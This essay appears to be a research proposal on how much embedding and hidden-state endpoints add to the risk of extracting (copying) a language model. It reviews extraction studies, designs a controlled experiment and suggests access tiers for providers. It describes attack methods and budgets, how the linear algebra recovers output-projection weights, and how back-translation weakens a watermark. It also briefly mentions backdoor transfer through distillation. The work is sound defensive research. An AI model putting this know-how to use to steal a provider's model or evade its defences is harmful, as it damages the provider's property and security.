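*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2026) compared six ways of copying a language model from its text, giving each 1,000 queries. Counting queries is reasonable when every attacker buys the same kind of output, but misleading when outputs have different prices.

An experiment that gives attackers equal numbers of queries instead of equal budgets would make embeddings look much less useful than they are. Suppose a 500-token answer from a chatbot costs half a cent (an invented price). Embedding the answer together with a 200-token prompt costs less than a hundredth of a cent at the rate for OpenAI's large embedding model. An attacker with $1,000 could buy 200,000 answers, or about 196,000 answers with an embedding for each. If each attacker were instead limited to 200,000 queries, one who wanted embeddings would get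 only 100,000 answers, even though the embeddings make up less than 2% of the total cost.

The budget should also include computing and storage. When Tamber and colleagues copied OpenAI's embedding model, training the larger student model cost more than twice as much as buying the vectors. For a model with a width of 4,096, the final hidden states of 200,000 texts of 700 tokens each would take up about 1.1 terabytes at 16 bits per number, and the states from 32 layers would take up about 37 terabytes. Hidden states also have no established market price, so researchers would have to test the budget at several assumed prices.

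*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how cost can change the assessment of an attack. One method copies an image classifier without any real images, but it makes 20 million queries. The target's dataset contains 60,000 images, which Amazon's labelling service would label for $2,400. The attack would therefore save money on labels only if each query cost less than $0.00012. An attacker who already had 3,000 of the owner's images could pay up to $0.80 per query before spending $2,400.

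### What an attacker could do without the victim

Shafran and colleagues also tested whether the victim's answers were worth buying. They trained copies on part of the victim's own training data, using three kinds of labels: the victim's full probabilities, its top choice alone, and the correct labels from the dataset. The copies were about equally accurate and learned at about the same speed. In these tests, the victim was only a "labeling oracle", a source of labels that the attacker might get more cheaply elsewhere.

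Having the victim's training images mattered much more. A copy reached 79.2% accuracy with 10% of those images and 92.1% with half, compared with the victim's 95.5%. An attacker with only 1% of the training images gained a lot from querying the victim with other images, but an attacker with half the training images gained at most 1.4%.

A test of embeddings should include a comparison student trained without access to the victim, using only public data and whatever answers the same budget can buy elsewhere. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the copy's skill came from the theft.

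The result may not carry over to chatbots. Shafran and colleagues tested image classifiers and a BERT model that judges how two sentences are related. Both tasks have short correct answers that people can supply cheaply, but answers to a long programming task are more expensive to produce. The laboratories that collected millions of Claude's answers evidently considered them worth the effort.

Studies also disagree about whether richer outputs help. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, analysed 47 papers on stealing image classifiers and say that earlier work found probabilities more useful than labels. An additional test by Shafran and colleagues may explain part of the disagreement. Probabilities did help when the attacker had little relevant data and sent inputs very different from the victim's training data. Embeddings might likewise help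 a poorly prepared attacker more than a well-prepared one, so researchers should test both kinds of attacker.

### Choosing the comparison

The idea of marginal risk became prominent in the debate over open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that the relevant question was how much such a model adds to what people can already do with closed models or a web search. They set out six steps for an assessment:

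1. Identify the threat and who might carry it out.
2. Describe the risk that already exists.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Show evidence of additional risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" found that six of the seven misuse studies it examined were incomplete. Research on embeddings has a similar gap at the fourth step of that paper's framework, which asks for evidence of marginal risk. For example, Tamber and colleagues had no control group.

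OpenAI made this kind of comparison before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how the company trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous tasks in biology and hacking, then compared it with existing models. The modified gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, and in biology it did at most slightly better than other open models. These results contributed to the decision to release the weights. A test of embeddings should also give the attacker every advantage before making the comparison.

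A series of comparisons can hide a growing risk if the baseline moves each time. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, call this the "boiling frog" effect. Suppose a provider sells text outputs, then adds log-probabilities, pooled vectors and hidden states in turn, and the score of the best copy an attacker can make rises from 64 to 66, 68 and 70. Each step stays within a limit of 3 points, but the total increase is 6. The provider should therefore also compare each new product with text alone.

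Williams and colleagues found that the safety frameworks of at least six AI companies referred to risk relative to competitors' models. A provider might similarly argue that its embedding endpoint adds no risk because its rivals sell embeddings too. That argument has some force if the attacker just wants a good chatbot and could copy any of several, but it fails if the attacker wants this provider's weights or architecture, which can't be recovered from a rival's endpoint.

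Providers should also state the increase in absolute terms, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends for AI risks generally. An attack that recovers 20 weights instead of 10 recovers twice as many, but 20 weights from a model with billions are useless.

### A proposed experiment

Nobody appears to have run the experiment proposed here. It would target an open-weight generative model, such as the 70-billion-parameter Llama model that Liu, Zhao and colleagues attacked. With the weights, researchers can switch each output on or off and check any recovered parameters against the real ones. They also avoid damaging a company's property, which Oliynyk and colleagues warn can happen even when the theft is for science.

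The experiment centers on six groups of students. T stands for text, L for log-probabilities, P for pooled vectors and H for the final hidden state of every token.

| Attacker's other access | No vectors | Pooled vectors | Per-token states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | T | T + P | T + H |
| Text and log-probabilities | T + L | T + L + P | T + L + H |

If the attacker has only text, the marginal risk of pooled vectors is the score with text and pooled vectors minus the score with text alone. If the attacker also has log-probabilities, it is the score with all three minus the score with text and log-probabilities. To resemble a restricted commercial API, the test should provide log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens and not allow logit bias.

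The researchers would produce realistic pooled vectors by retraining a copy of the victim model as an embedding model, then averaging, projecting and rescaling its hidden states. They would also pool vectors from the victim model without retraining it, and compare the two sets to measure how much protection the retraining provides.

Two more groups would make the results easier to interpret. One student would get nothing from the victim, and the other would get the victim's text plus vectors from a free, unrelated embedding model. If the second student does as well as T + P, the improvement came from having embeddings of any kind, and the attacker didn't need the victim's embedding endpoint.

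The T + L + H group also serves as a check on the experiment. By linear algebra, an attacker in this group should be able to recover the rows of the output projection matrix for common tokens. If the attacker fails, the researchers have probably made a mistake, and a finding that pooled vectors add nothing would not be credible.

Recent research on ordinary distillation gives some idea of the effect size to look for. In *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs* (2026), a student model trained on logits scored 59.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 65.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Adding hidden states raised the scores to 60.6% and 67.5%. A student trained on hidden states without logits scored about 28% and 4%, which suggests that hidden states work better as a supplement to logits than as a replacement for them.

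Other results conflict. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (2026) reports a gain of 2–3% from adding hidden states, but its student models started from selected layers of the teacher, which an outside attacker doesn't have. *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training* (2026) found that distilling hidden layers gave no consistent gain over well-tuned distillation from logits with the same amount of computing. An experiment could therefore find a false benefit from embeddings if it carefully tuned only the groups that used them.

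These studies suggest the experiment must be able to detect differences of 1 to 3 points. The effect could be larger for an attacker who has only text, because the students in these studies already had logits.

Each group should run at several budgets, perhaps $100, $1,000 and $10,000, and with at least two kinds of student. One could come from the victim's model family, but another should not. Liu, Zhao and colleagues always paired a victim with a smaller model from the same family, and an outside attacker may not have such a closely related model to start from.

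Every combination also needs several seeds, the numbers that set the random choices in training, because results can vary from one seed to another. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) measures how well a backdoor, a behaviour that a secret trigger sets off, passes from teacher to student. With one Qwen model, students trained on text alone acquired 77% of the effect that full distillation produced. The shortfall was 0.18, 0.12 and 0.04 across the three seeds, and the 95% interval for the smallest included zero. A researcher who ran only that seed might have concluded that training on text alone worked as well as full distillation.

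Researchers should report three results separately, because a combined score could hide differences between them: capability on tasks that the copyist's prompts didn't include, agreement with the victim, and parameters recovered. In the comparison by Liu, Zhao and colleagues, Model Leeching scored 61.1% on capability, almost the best of the six methods, but only 0.07 on a measure of similarity to the victim's answers. QEDKS scored 59.1% on capability and 0.35 on similarity. For parameters, researchers should count exactly recovered weights separately from those known only up to an unknown matrix.

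The first runs should have no defences, to measure what the outputs reveal. Later runs should add the defences a provider would use in practice, for both text and vectors, and let the attacker adapt. Liu, Zhao and colleagues found that one defence weakened QEDKS but barely affected two other attacks, so an attacker who knows about a defence can switch methods. Evading a defence can also make the copy less accurate. Translating the victim's answers into French and back weakened a watermark called Radioactivity, but it lowered the copy's accuracy from 58.1% to 48.6%.

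Testing six groups at three budgets, with two student models, five seeds and two defence settings, would require 360 training runs, not counting the extra groups. The researchers could start with T and T + P at the middle budget and expand only if the results were inconclusive.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A student scores 40 before training, and the victim scores 80. After training on $1,000 worth of text, the student scores 64. With the same budget split between text and embeddings, it scores 66. The share of the gap that each copy closes is

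share = (copy − start) / (victim − start)

The share of the gap closed is 24/40 (0.60) with text alone and 26/40 (0.65) when embeddings are added, so the measured marginal risk is 2 points, or 0.05 of the gap.

Now suppose the 95% confidence interval for the 2-point difference runs from −4 to 8. The data are consistent with embeddings adding nothing and with embeddings closing another fifth of the gap, so the test has not established whether they add risk. It would be wrong to report either that embeddings improve copies by 2 points or that they are safe because the difference is not statistically significant.

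To reach a decision, the provider has to choose the smallest difference that would matter before seeing the results. If it chooses 3 points, the possible outcomes look like this:

| Measured difference | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4 to 8 | Undecided |
| 6 | 4 to 8 | Embeddings add a risk that matters |
| 0.5 | −1 to 2 | Any added risk is too small to matter |
| 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 | Embeddings help, but too little to matter |

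A clear answer may require many runs. The interval narrows with the square root of the number of runs, so shrinking it from 6 points on each side to 1.5 takes about 16 times as many. Researchers can reduce the number needed by giving both groups the same prompts and seeds, which cancels some of the random variation they share, and by using more test questions.

A difference in points also doesn't measure how much an attacker would pay for it. The researchers should find out how much it would cost to reach 66 with text alone. If it would cost $1,300, the embeddings are worth $300 to this attacker. But extra text may not help. When Liu, Zhao and colleagues raised the number of queries from 1,000 to 10,000, the capability of the copies made with Model Leeching fell sharply. If text alone could never get past 65, those 2 points would be worth much more than $300 to an attacker who needed them.

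### Evidence that is not enough

A copy's vectors can have a high cosine similarity to the original's even if the copy doesn't work. Embeddings often share a large common component, which raises the similarity even between unrelated texts. For example, the vectors (0.95, 0.31) and (0.95, −0.31) have a cosine similarity of about 0.81, although the only number that distinguishes them has the opposite sign. A copy that learned only the common component would score well on similarity but be useless for search.

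A successful copy doesn't prove much either if the experiment has no control group, as the *StolenEncoder* copy that outscored its target illustrates.

Counting the bits in each answer is also a poor substitute for an experiment, because the number of bits limits what an attacker could learn but doesn't predict what a student model will learn. A full set of probabilities contains far more information than one label, but it gave the copies made by Shafran and colleagues almost no advantage when the attacker had suitable data. In the mathematics experiment, ordinary fine-tuning and ROPD both received only text from the teacher, but their scores differed by almost 29 points.

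Inversion results don't count either, because they concern the privacy of the text.

### What only the provider can find out

Some of the most useful evidence is in the provider's own records. *Caliber* (2026) notes that a provider sees the account, network address and timing of every query. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) says that signs of copying may appear only across many requests. Outsiders don't have access to that traffic.

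A provider could check whether the accounts it has caught copying its chatbot also embed the chatbot's answers. If most copying campaigns did this, their operators would presumably have found the vectors useful. In the campaigns that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have described, the operators were after text. That is weak evidence that vectors add little, since the companies may not have looked for embedding requests, and an operator could buy the vectors through a different account. Embedding a chatbot's answers isn't suspicious in itself, because honest customers do it to make old conversations searchable.

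The provider also knows how its embedding model is related to its generating model, and it could test that link without training any student models. It would run 100,000 texts through both models, fit a matrix that predicts the generating model's logits from the embeddings, and test the matrix on new texts. It would then repeat the process with embeddings from an unrelated open model. If both sets of embeddings predict the logits about equally well, the endpoint probably reveals little that is specific to the generating model, though a nonlinear method might still find something the matrix missed. If the provider's own embeddings do much better, the provider should run the full experiment before selling them more widely.

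The provider could publish the two scores without revealing any weights. An outside evaluator should check the calculation, since the provider has a commercial interest in a reassuring answer.

### From findings to an access tier

Even a precise estimate of marginal risk isn't enough to decide who should get access. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework can't be used on its own to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the benefits of release or the downsides of withholding the model. Restricting an embedding endpoint also has downsides, since a company that loses access has to switch to another model and embed its whole archive again.

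While the evidence is missing, a provider should also base its decisions on how much a restriction would hurt honest users. It should keep selling pooled vectors from a retrained model while it investigates, but withhold raw hidden states, which customers hardly need.

Evaluators may need hidden states for their tests. A provider can let them analyse the states on its own computers and take away only the results. This slows their work and makes them depend on the provider's equipment, but it is better for safety than refusing access.

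In the table below, the threshold is the smallest difference that the provider decided in advance would matter. Every row after the first concerns theft of the generating model.

| What the endpoint returns | Finding | Who should get access | Loss to honest users and evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors on public sale, with the embedding model itself as the target | Customers can make a working copy | All customers, with account checks and contract terms | Very small |
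| Pooled vectors from a model with no link to the generating model | An outside evaluator confirms there is no link | All customers | None |
| Pooled vectors from a retrained version of the generating model | No test yet, or an interval that includes the threshold | All customers, with the same account checks as for text, while testing continues | Very small |
| Pooled vectors from a retrained version of the generating model | The whole interval is below the threshold, and the attacker recovers no weights | All customers | None |
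| Pooled vectors from a retrained version of the generating model | The whole interval is above the threshold | Customers whose identity and purpose the provider has checked | Large, since others must switch models and embed their archives again |
| Pooled hidden states of the generating model without retraining | No test yet, or evidence of added risk | Approved researchers and evaluators | Small, since retrained models give better search results |
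| The generating model's final hidden state for every token | With log-probabilities, an attacker can calculate the output projection matrix | Approved evaluators, who use log-probabilities only on the provider's computers | Moderate for evaluators who need both, small for customers |
| States entering and leaving every weight matrix, or the input embedding table | An attacker can calculate or directly read many of the weights | Evaluators working on the provider's computers, with the same security as for the weights | Large for evaluators who want to use their own equipment, almost none for customers |
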